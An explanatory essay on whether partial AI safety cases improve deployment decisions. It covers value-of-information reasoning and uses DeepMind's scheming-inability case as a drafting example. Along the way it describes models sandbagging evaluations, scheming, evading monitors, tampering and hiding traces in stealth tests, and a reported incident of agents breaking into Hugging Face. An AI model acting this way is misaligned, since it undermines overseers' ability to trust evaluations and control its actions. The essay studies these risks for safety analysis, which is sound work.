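# Whether incomplete AI safety cases improve decisions

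## What an incomplete safety case is, and what is disputed about it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write them, often because a regulator must approve one before granting a licence. The practice developed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that a product followed specific design rules, which critics said gave nobody a reason to assess the product's overall safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and proposes the same tool for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would write the case before a major decision such as a release, somebody else would review it, and a board or a regulator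 would decide.

A safety case has to explain why its test results are enough to show that the system is safe. With very capable AI, that explanation may still be unfinished or weak when the decision has to be made.

### The parts of a safety case

For example, a parent has built a treehouse, four children want to climb up, and a cautious grandparent asks for reasons to believe it is safe.

The parent first defines "safe enough" by setting an objective, that no child will be badly hurt by a collapse or a fall. The parent then sets the scope, the conditions under which the argument is supposed to hold: at most four children, none over ten, in dry weather, this summer only. The top-level claim, which the rest of the case has to establish, is that the treehouse meets the objective within that scope. Three smaller claims support it. The trunk is sound, the platform can bear the children, and the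 railing will hold a child who leans on it. Each claim needs evidence, so a tree surgeon inspects the trunk, an adult throws a shoulder against the railing, and the parent leaves twelve 20 kg sandbags on the platform overnight, twice the children's combined 120 kg. The argument is the reasoning that connects all these parts, including why double the weight is a fair test for children who jump.

Buhl and colleagues name four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments (including the claims), evidence and scope. They illustrate these with an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. Their objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. To meet it, they use an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Experts set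 capability "red lines", and tests indicate that the model stays short of them. The evidence includes the record of the expert consultation, the evaluation results, and a report from outside red-teamers, people who try to make the system do harm. The scope allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

Whether a safety case succeeds depends heavily on the number in its objective, and authors choose very different ones. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment. For a one-year deployment and a roughly similar scale of harm, that is ten thousand times laxer than one in ten million. Both figures are only illustrations, but an argument that easily meets the first could fall far short of the second.

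### Incomplete, low-assurance and failed

Suppose the tree surgeon cannot come until Thursday. The parent's safety case is incomplete because a claim it needs, the one about the trunk, has no argument or evidence yet. This gap is easy to see because the claim is written down with a blank beside it. Another gap is harder to spot because the case contains no claim about the ladder, which a child could fall off.

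Now suppose a neighbour looks at the tree from the lawn and says it seems fine, and the parent adds a few lines about the ladder. Every claim now has an argument and some evidence, but a glance from the lawn is weak evidence that the trunk will hold four children. This safety case is low-assurance. Assurance is justified confidence that the top-level claim is true, and the argument here is complete but justifies less confidence than the decision requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a typical safety case leaves residual doubt even when many of its elements are very well supported. How much doubt is too much depends on the decision. The neighbour's opinion might be enough for the parent to go up alone and take a closer look.

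A case has failed when someone shows that a claim it needs is false, or raises an objection that removes the claim's support. For example, the tree surgeon may find rot, or the grandparent may read the labels on the sandbags and discover that they hold 10 kg each, not 20. If the bags hold 10 kg, the platform has carried only 120 kg, the weight of the children standing still. It may still be strong enough for them to jump on, but the parent no longer has evidence that it is. The labels are a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

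An AI developer might make an inability argument, claiming that a model cannot do certain dangerous tasks because it failed them in testing. If a reviewer then shows that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, the argument loses its support even if the model truly cannot do the tasks. Buhl and colleagues expect behavioural evidence to become harder to rely on because future systems may adjust their behaviour to pass evaluations.

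Confusing these conditions leads to mistakes in both directions. A critic who treats a blank as a failure claims to know of a danger that nobody has looked for. A developer who lists a failure as "further work" keeps relying on support the case no longer has, which is the worse mistake when a release depends on that support. A long document can contain a blank, a thinly supported claim and a refuted one. If the top-level claim needs the refuted one, the case has failed, even if the rest is good.

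Some definitions exclude incomplete safety cases. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes a Ministry of Defence standard under which a safety case has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", which on a strict reading rules out an unfinished one. For Clymer and colleagues, a safety case must put the estimated probability of catastrophe below the acceptable threshold. People who have to write or review documents that fall short of these definitions need the looser usage, in which a safety case can be good or bad.

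### Sketches and real decisions

Much of the published work on AI safety cases consists of sketches. A safety case sketch outlines how a case might run, often for a system that does not exist, so that people can find out what is missing. In 2024 AISI planned a series of sketches for models more advanced than any then available, focusing on loss of human control. Writing such a sketch requires assuming the results of experiments that nobody has run, or the existence of methods that nobody has developed. AISI wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if some details had to be guessed, because readers can find holes in a specific proposal more easily than in a general one. It did not expect the sketches to provide high confidence.

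A parent's pencil drawing of a treehouse, with "get trunk checked" in the margin, is a sketch until children are waiting to climb and the parent uses it to decide whether they may. It is then an incomplete safety case, and somebody has to accept or refuse the risk of an unchecked trunk.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to sketch the safety argument for a real system while they are still designing and training it, fill it in before deployment and keep it current afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for attention throughout a system's life, and argues that existing work on safety cases for AI alignment needs firmer foundations if companies are to base their risk management on it.

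Buhl and colleagues tell developers to produce safety cases before the methods are settled, since writing the cases is how the methods will improve. They also tell decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust. A board that receives an early case therefore has a document that even advocates of safety cases think it should not base its decision on.

### Why few expect complete cases soon

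In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, which say that a system is not capable of doing harm. Those arguments stop working as capabilities grow. A developer then has to show that safeguards would stop a capable system from doing harm, or that the system would not try, and nobody has well-established methods for showing either. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would extend to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

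In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (23 January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives AI companies less than a 20% chance of producing safety cases that show a total existential risk below 0.25% over a company's whole lifetime. The estimate assumes that within four years (by early 2029) companies build AI systems that outperform top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely. He chose 0.25% as an illustrative threshold at which going ahead without further delay would be roughly acceptable on typical moral views, and he has some sympathy for a figure of 1%.

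One of his two main reasons is the risk of theft. A company would have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. He thinks no company is likely to manage that in four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

The other is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Greenblatt gives about a 15% chance that all the evidence comes out well, including the system's architecture, its behaviour in tests, and experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave. Even then, he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%. To lower that to 0.25%, the developer needs further evidence that is about 13 times more probable if the system is safe than if it is not. This might come from control measures, the monitoring and restrictions meant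 to work even if the model is hostile. But he sees perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not get a tenfold improvement from control and remain competitive.

It is easier for a developer to have a high chance of being safe than to have grounds for being sure of it. Even if there is an 80% chance that scheming is not a problem, the developer may have no way to tell whether it is in that 80%.

These are one researcher's judgements. Greenblatt expects estimates of how likely scheming is to depend heavily on a person's prior beliefs, so a reader who starts out thinking scheming is improbable will think the bar is easier to meet. He considers cases for a laxer bar of 5% risk more viable, though he thinks they would probably still need the same extreme level of security.

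He also doubts that any of these companies would hold back on its own because it could not write a good enough case, and he thinks the more responsible ones probably should not, since they could use their systems to reduce the risk from everyone else. If that is right, powerful systems will go into use with partial arguments or none, which makes the question urgent. Some companies were using the term "safety case" before he wrote. In 2024 AISI noted that Google DeepMind's plans for highly capable models included a "safety case with red team validation". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced.

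### What the two sides claim

Most of the benefits that advocates claim do not require the argument to succeed. A parent who has to write down why a treehouse is safe may notice a problem with the ladder. Buhl and colleagues think exposing such gaps is especially important in AI, where risk assessment is new and therefore prone to error. Writing also makes assumptions explicit. If a safeguard stops working after release, readers can trace which claims depended on it, and people who disagree about the argument can find the step they disagree on.

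AISI treats the wide disagreement among researchers as a reason to start writing safety cases early, because outsiders can inspect and criticise a published argument, improve it and do the research it lacks. It also expects that identifying missing evidence will help set priorities for models that do not exist yet. Knowing what is missing can guide engineering inside a company too. In Buhl and colleagues' scheme, a developer uses an early sketch to choose safeguards during training, such as filtering dangerous material out of the data. Advocates base these claims mainly on reasoning and practitioners' opinion, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

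Critics worry most about false confidence. An adequate safety case is very hard to write and review, so an inadequate one can be mistaken for an adequate one. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review into the loss of a British military aircraft, spoke of a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Clymer and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that the arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. Readers can see a blank beside a listed claim, but they can't see that a threat is missing if nobody thought of it, and an orderly document may discourage them from looking. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case also puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe, and that a company which emphasises safety cases makes its employees less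 likely to look for evidence of danger.

Buhl and colleagues say one purpose of a safety case is to build trust with users, governments and the firms that build on a model. A further worry is that this trust could make a deployment seem legitimate even when the argument for it is weak. Greenblatt expects pressure to make the document present the company favorably, and he expects the company to go ahead anyway if nobody can write a good safety case. He would prefer a risk report, which collects the strongest evidence on both sides without having to conclude that the system is safe.

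Greenblatt also gives the best objection to his own position, which is that developers should carry the burden of proof and a risk report relieves them of it. Evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide what looks bad or decline to look for it. In those conditions, "the company cannot show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, while "nobody has compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with developers but doubts that news of a badly argued safety case would move anyone to strong action. He nevertheless wants developers to admit openly when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and he thinks it plausible that they should still attempt a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others can criticize it.

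## Naming the decision the document could change

A safety case or risk report can improve a decision only if somebody might decide differently after reading it. If a grandparent will let the children climb a tree whatever a tree surgeon finds, waiting for the inspection gains nothing, however much the surgeon learns about the trunk. So it helps to ask which decision a safety case could change, and how valuable that change would be, before asking how good the case has to be.

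### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. To calculate it, a decision-maker first finds the option with the highest expected value on present knowledge. They then find the expected value of the best option for each result the evidence might show, and average these values, weighting each by the probability of that result. The value of information is this average minus the expected value of the option they would choose on present knowledge.

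Let H₁, H₂ and so on be the ways the world might be ("the model is dangerous", "the model is not dangerous"). Let the A's be the options, the E's the possible results, and u(A, H) how good option A is if H is true.

Value of deciding now = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ)

Value of deciding afterwards = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ)

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of the difference, the gain in expected utility and the most a decision-maker should pay to see the evidence. The two are equal if the decision-maker values a gamble at its average payoff, which the example below assumes.

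### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence never has a negative value for someone who updates correctly and then chooses the best option. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on a lot of evidence rather than one based on a little, if each correctly reflects its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that several people had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

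The proof starts from the fact that the chance of danger the decision-maker assigns to a model today is an average of the chances they would assign after each possible result. Both formulas therefore average over the same results and the same worlds. The only difference is that someone who decides now must pick one option for all the results, while someone who waits can pick a separate option for each. The person who waits could still pick the same option every time and do as well as someone who decides now, and they would switch only to an option they expect to be better.

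According to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, waiting for a result gains nothing if every result would lead to the same act or if the decision-maker is already certain what the result will be. Otherwise the gain is positive.

The theorem applies to unread test logs that a company already holds as well as to new experiments, because Good counted looking through one's own records as an observation. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for evidence that makes a claim more or less probable without settling it, as most evidence in a safety case does.

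Skyrms extends it further, to a person who observes nothing and only thinks the matter through. This matters for safety cases because writing one may consist largely of working out what existing tests imply. He requires the person to regard the coming change of mind as learning. In particular, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the person expects to hold afterwards. A board fails this condition if it knows that a polished document will leave it more confident whatever the model is like.

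### What the theorem assumes

The evidence has to be free. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that this means getting it must take no time and displace no other opportunities, as well as require no money. No safety case meets this condition, because engineers spend weeks on it that they could have spent on safeguards. For real cases, the writer has to subtract these losses from the gain.

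The decision-maker also has to update correctly and then choose the best option, and has to know beforehand that they will do both. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. More knowledge is bad for that person, and it can also be bad for a reader whom a safety case misleads.

Ahmed and Salow argue that blurred evidence can mislead even someone who makes no mistakes of this kind. Suppose an unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of sixty directions, and a glance narrows it down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at an odd position, two of those three are even, so the glance makes "even" look twice as likely as "odd". Anyone who bets on odd or even after a glance will bet on the wrong one. The argument works only if people can be unsure exactly what evidence a glance has given them, which other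 philosophers dispute. But a reviewer who finishes two hundred pages with an impression they couldn't fully describe may be in a similar situation.

Getting the evidence must not change the situation either. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which leaves it useless when he needs it. Similarly, publishing a safety case that describes a safeguard's weak point could help an attacker get past the safeguard.

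Finally, the theorem leaves out how other people respond. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee no longer holds in strategic settings, where a person's actions alter the probabilities of the outcomes they are predicting. If a rival speeds up on hearing that a developer may delay, the developer could end up worse off for having looked at the evidence.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average, so information worth having can still turn out to be wrong.

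### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's board thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous. Before counting any harm, release is worth 10 without safeguards and 7 with them, because safeguards are expensive and get in users' way. Delay is worth 0. If the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards will cause harm valued at -1,000. Safeguards cut the chance of harm to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

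Without a safety case, the expected harm from a full release is 2% of 1,000, or 20, so a full release has a net value of 10 − 20 = −10. With safeguards, the expected harm falls to 4 and the net value is 7 − 4 = 3, so releasing with safeguards is the best choice.

Now the developer's staff write a partial case. Writing it exposes a serious gap with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.2 if it is not. Of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous and 980 would not. The staff would find a gap in 16 of the dangerous ones and 196 of the others, or 212 in all. Finding a gap therefore raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 2% to about 7.5% (16 in 212), and finding none lowers it to about 0.5% (4 in 788).

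| Option | Before the case | Gap exposed | No gap exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Full release | −10 | −65.5 | 4.9 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | −8.1 | 6.0 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The board should delay if there is a gap and release with safeguards if there isn't. Delay happens 21.2% of the time and is worth 0, and release happens 78.8% of the time and is worth just under 6, so the average value is 4.72. The board could get 3 without the case, so the case adds 1.72. If the effort of writing it outweighs that gain, it isn't worth writing for this decision.

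Of the 212 gaps, 196 are false alarms, found in models that would have done no harm. Delaying is still right because the models with the other 16 would have done so much harm. A test that always showed whether the model was dangerous would add 6.8, so the partial case provides about a quarter of the possible gain.

On these figures, the board should release the model with safeguards if the chance of danger is between about 0.4% and 3.5%, delay if it is higher, and release without safeguards if it is lower. An exposed gap raises the board's estimate of that chance well above 3.5%, but finding no gap doesn't lower it below 0.4%. This partial case can therefore justify a delay but not dropping the safeguards.

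### When the findings would change nothing

Now suppose competition rules out delay, because the developer would lose its customers to a rival. If there is a gap, release with safeguards is worth −8.1 and full release is worth −65.5. The board learns from a gap that the model is nearly four times as likely to be dangerous as it thought, but it chooses safeguards whether or not there is one. That choice is worth 3 on average, the same as before, so the case adds no value.

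This is the core of an objection from Ryan Greenblatt. He worries that some people are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were reassuring, but wouldn't change what anyone does if they showed danger. In the example without delay, the board could change its choice only if a finding were reassuring enough to make it drop the safeguards.

A test can be useful for reassurance and nearly useless for warning, but only up to a point, as Greenblatt acknowledges. If a reassuring result would lower the estimate of danger, an alarming one must raise it, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average to the current one. But a test might be built so that a reassuring result is rare and lowers the estimate a lot, while an alarming result is common and raises it only slightly.

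He would rather see tests that could produce evidence of danger that people outside the project can follow and check, or tests that show which safety techniques work best. He likewise prefers analysing risk to arguing for safety when development would probably go ahead anyway. He doubts that AI companies would pause even if they thought their work carried a 5% chance of existential catastrophe each year, though he thinks some would if their leaders believed the figure was above 50%. Clear evidence of danger might still lead a company to warn the public, which could change a government's decision.

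Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, thinks AI safety researchers focus far too much on situations in which companies would accept expensive and inconvenient measures, and that safety cases get more attention than they deserve as a result. He says this is partly because company staff have a reason to avoid saying how much delay their employer would tolerate, since an accurate answer would make the company sound reckless. People outside the companies also avoid the subject. They fear that discussing cheap measures openly would make it more acceptable for companies to adopt nothing else, and some hope that asking for a lot will win at least small concessions.

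If Shlegeris is right, the options listed at the top of a safety case may not be the ones the board is choosing between. If a board lists delay but would never choose it, it will value the example's partial case at 1.72 when its true value is zero.

### Choices between full release and none

The objection is weaker when a developer has more than two or three options, as is usually the case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment decisions as covering whether, how and under what conditions to release a system, with a new assessment after each added safeguard. A developer can give access to fewer people, monitor them more closely, release a month later or do more research first.

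Suppose that competition still rules out delay in the example, but the developer can offer the model to a few vetted customers. This narrow release has a benefit of only 2, but it cuts the chance of harm by a factor of 20. Before the case, its expected value is 1, so a wider release with safeguards is still better. If the case reveals a gap, the narrow release is worth −1.8, compared with −8.1 for the wider release. The board can then switch to the narrow release, so the partial case adds 1.34, most of what it added when delay was possible.

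Fairly weak evidence can change this decision because it is already close: narrow release becomes the better choice once the chance of danger passes 3.3%. A much poorer case might expose a gap in 40% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Finding a gap would then raise the chance of danger only to 3.9%, but the board would switch to narrow release, and the case would add 0.18. If the case exposed a gap in only 30% of dangerous models, finding one would raise the chance to just 3%, the board would not switch, and the case would be worthless for this decision.

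OpenAI made several choices of this intermediate kind in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how staff trying out a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

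In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical" cyber capability under the company's own risk framework. It was also dealing with the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work and let some continue in more secure environments. Once it had decided that Astra might be that capable, it extended its monitoring to all Astra use involving tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.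 It kept its largest planned training run on hold and used smaller runs to gather more evidence.

These episodes show that a developer under commercial pressure can act on incomplete evidence, but not that a safety case would have had the same effect. Nobody had to read a structured argument to learn about the break-in. It is much closer to Greenblatt's legible evidence of danger than to a claim whose evidence is missing. A two-week pause also fits his expectation that companies will delay only briefly for safety. The evidence about Astra's capabilities counts more against his view, since OpenAI made real sacrifices because of something the model might be able to do.

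Greenblatt partly accepts this. He thinks that failing to make a safety case for a laxer standard would push companies towards more safeguards, but only slightly, and even less at the less responsible ones. He also thinks it could be reasonable for a company to use safety cases to direct its own safety work. The disagreement is therefore about how often a board is close enough to changing its decision for a partial argument to persuade it, which will vary by company and decision.

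### What to settle before writing

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that nobody can properly justify a decision to deploy or not to deploy a frontier model without enough understanding. That understanding must cover the system, the argument for its safety, and the decision itself, including how it is framed. A writer can settle most of the framing by answering four questions.

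A safety case should name the people with the authority to choose each option, because "the company" is too vague. OpenAI's September guidelines for training runs are more specific. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them can veto the run. When each reviewer has a veto, a finding that worries only one of them can change the outcome, so the writer needs to know what would worry the most doubtful reviewer.

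The date of the decision matters because evidence that arrives afterward can't inform it, so a modest test that finishes in time can be more useful than a thorough one that doesn't. There may be several dates. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by its own staff, and another before the model goes to outside users. A gap that is tolerable at the first review may not be tolerable at the last. Some decisions must be made much faster. According to Help Net Security, when OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

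The list of options should include only what the decision-makers would really do, including intermediate choices that are easy to forget in a debate about whether to release. Shlegeris's point suggests asking them in private how long a delay they would accept, since they may name a longer one in public. If they would accept two weeks, the list should include "delay by two weeks" rather than "delay until safe".

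The writer should state which findings would change the decision. After working through the counterexamples to Good's theorem, Ahmed and Salow conclude that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing that. For the invented model, the writer could write, "If we find a serious gap, we delay. If we don't, we release with safeguards." Greenblatt similarly suggests that people who disagree with him write down in advance what evidence would change their minds, so that they don't get used to danger by small steps. Writing it down doesn't bind anyone to act, but it makes a change of standard visible. If the same option appears beside every possible finding, the writer should look for another decision that the case could change, such as which safeguard to build first, or spend the time on something else.

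## Writing a partial case so that its gaps and assumptions show

Once the writer knows who will decide and what their options are, drafting takes four steps. The writer states the top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims, marks how each of the lowest claims is supported, and records the doubts about them.

A safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in May 2025 illustrates each step. It is an inability argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's language models. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, and found it more explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses than most public justifications for deploying frontier models. Its drafting faults are easy to find partly because DeepMind wrote so much down.

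### The argument and the tests

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would have to be as good as the most skilled humans at getting around oversight (stealth), and able to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which it is running (basic situational awareness). DeepMind then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

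This gives the case two branches. In the stealth branch, the argument is that the model would need stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm, and it doesn't have it. The awareness branch is the same argument about basic situational awareness. Either branch would be enough on its own if all its claims were true.

The tests can't show that severe harm requires these abilities, so DeepMind supports that claim in other ways. For stealth, it compares the model with employees. Company oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees. For situational awareness, DeepMind cites earlier writing on how a misaligned model might deceive its developers.

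There are five stealth tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one in which the model works in customer support and has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following rules. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and deducts points. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. In another test it has to tamper with something and remove the traces, and in a third it has to word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. A fourth measures whether it can steer a person's decision. The models DeepMind tested did fairly well at this, swaying people without detection 35–56% of the time.

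Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to change a settings file. In one of these, the file severely limits how much the model can write at a time, but the task needs a longer answer. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and edits the file. The remaining two tests involve a broken tool and information kept in logs.

DeepMind later ran the tests on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, giving it 50 attempts. It solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges with reported results. DeepMind describes this performance as broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two awareness challenges and a much lower score on one stealth challenge.

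### Stating the top-level claim

A top-level claim should name the system, the setting, the harm and when the claim expires. DeepMind's claim that model X in deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" leaves all four unclear.

Model X might be the model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and the software that runs it. Giving the model internet access changes that larger system but not the model itself. Deployment Y is "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's employees, who number about 185,000.

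The case doesn't define severe harm. Elsewhere DeepMind describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Without a threshold, a reviewer can't check whether a model is incapable of causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own threshold, which was a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It is reasonable to say that a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm society will tolerate, but a developer can still choose a threshold and let readers object to it.

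The claim in the diagram is also broader than the argument beneath it. In the text, DeepMind calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing harm through scheming. The diagram's claim omits both "almost certainly" and the reference to scheming. A board member who looked only at the diagram might think the case also covered accidents and misuse.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie that period to anything measurable. A date is a weak limit on an inability argument, because the developer spends those months making its models better at planning and understanding their surroundings. Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company also makes a new assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the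 risk. This condition helps outsiders only if they can see the scores. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complains that DeepMind published no details when it reported that its next model had improved on the misalignment tests but was too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

The writer should also say what will replace the argument when it expires. Under DeepMind's 2026 framework, a model that reaches the threshold for stealth and situational awareness gets periodic risk assessments, which consider its inclinations and the company's defences as well as its abilities. The framework requires a safety case only at higher thresholds, such as when a model can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

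Here is a fuller version of the claim, with invented details:

> Scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro will not cause an incident that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $1 billion while DeepMind's research staff use the model with tools for running code but no internet access, and a person reviews every code change. This claim expires after four months, or earlier if the model, its tools or its users change, or if any version solves five of the eleven awareness tests.

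This version is longer and easier to prove wrong. If a team at Google Maps asks to use the model, anyone can see that the case doesn't cover them.

A partial case should also state its purpose. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. Other documents didn't settle this. The model's public summary cites the case, but the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment thresholds as "intended for illustration only".

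### Breaking the claim into smaller ones

Together, the smaller claims should be enough to establish the larger one. To check this, the writer assumes that every smaller claim is true and looks for a way the larger one could still be false. With this check, the parent would have noticed that the treehouse case needed a claim about the ladder.

In DeepMind's case, the check shows how much depends on the claim that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. If that claim is true, DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one of them, so the case seems to have a backup argument. But if a stealthy model could do severe harm without situational awareness, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks stealth. Similarly, the published guidance for one of the standard notations discourages "or" arguments because readers often need both claims to be confident enough.

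The comparison with employees also depends on three smaller claims. Ordinary oversight must have been enough to keep all but the most skilled staff from causing severe harm. The company must oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees staff, and the model must be enough like a person for that kind of oversight to work on it.

None of these claims is about test scores. DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro report summarises the misalignment result in one table row, which gives the two scores and the verdict that the model has not reached the threshold. A reader of that row would have no reason to think that the argument behind the tests depends on how carefully engineers check AI-written code. The written argument makes that dependence visible, which is one of the benefits advocates claim for safety cases. DeepMind's researchers may have known about this dependence before they drew the diagram,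 so the example is better evidence that writing out the argument helps readers than that it helps authors.

### Marking the lowest claims

The writer should give one of three marks to each claim that the argument doesn't break down further. A claim is *supported* if there is evidence for it and a stated reason why the evidence bears on it. It is *assumed* if the writer takes it as true without showing it. It is *not yet argued* if the writer still needs to support it.

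The most tempting mistake is to present an assumption as evidence. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm rests on "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues looked for these and found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. The claim should have been marked "assumed". A board that sees "threat modelling and examples" will probably move on to the next claim, but if it sees "assumed", it can ask whether it is willing to make the same assumption, and someone can begin to test it.

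Both standard notations for safety cases allow for unfinished arguments. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold claims (called goals), parallelograms hold strategies for breaking goals down, circles hold evidence, and ovals marked "A" hold assumptions. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, so readers can find the acknowledged gaps by looking for diamonds.

In Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), an unfinished branch appears as a claim with nothing below it. The writer should label it as unfinished, because an empty space could also mean that the writer thought the claim was obvious. Between a claim and its evidence, CAE requires an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Wherever a claim splits into smaller ones, CAE also calls for a "side-warrant", a statement of why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one.

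DeepMind's diagram has no arguments of the first kind. One of its claims is that the stealth tests reflect the stealth a model would need for real scheming, and the evidence attached is the tests themselves. The diagram gives no reason to think that a model that can't cheat at customer support also can't sabotage research. The same omission occurs in a published CAE outline that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points to, where the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

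AISI notes that writers can combine either notation with ordinary prose. It is not sure how much structure suits AI safety cases, and it expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the format. A plain table can hold the same marks as a diagram. Using these three marks, DeepMind's lowest claims might look like this:

| Lowest claim | Mark | A doubt DeepMind raised | Branch that falls if the claim is false |
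|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled staff from causing severe harm | Assumed | – | Stealth |
| The company will oversee the model at least as closely as staff | Assumed | Commercial pressure may weaken oversight | Stealth |
| The model is enough like a person for that oversight to work | Assumed | It may act too fast for people to follow | Stealth |
| The stealth tests reflect what real scheming takes | Not yet argued | The tests may be too specific | Stealth |
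| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Supported | The human scores are few and noisy | Stealth |
| Severe harm takes basic situational awareness | Assumed | – | Awareness |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Not yet argued | The tests may be too specific | Awareness |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Supported | It may have held back | Awareness |

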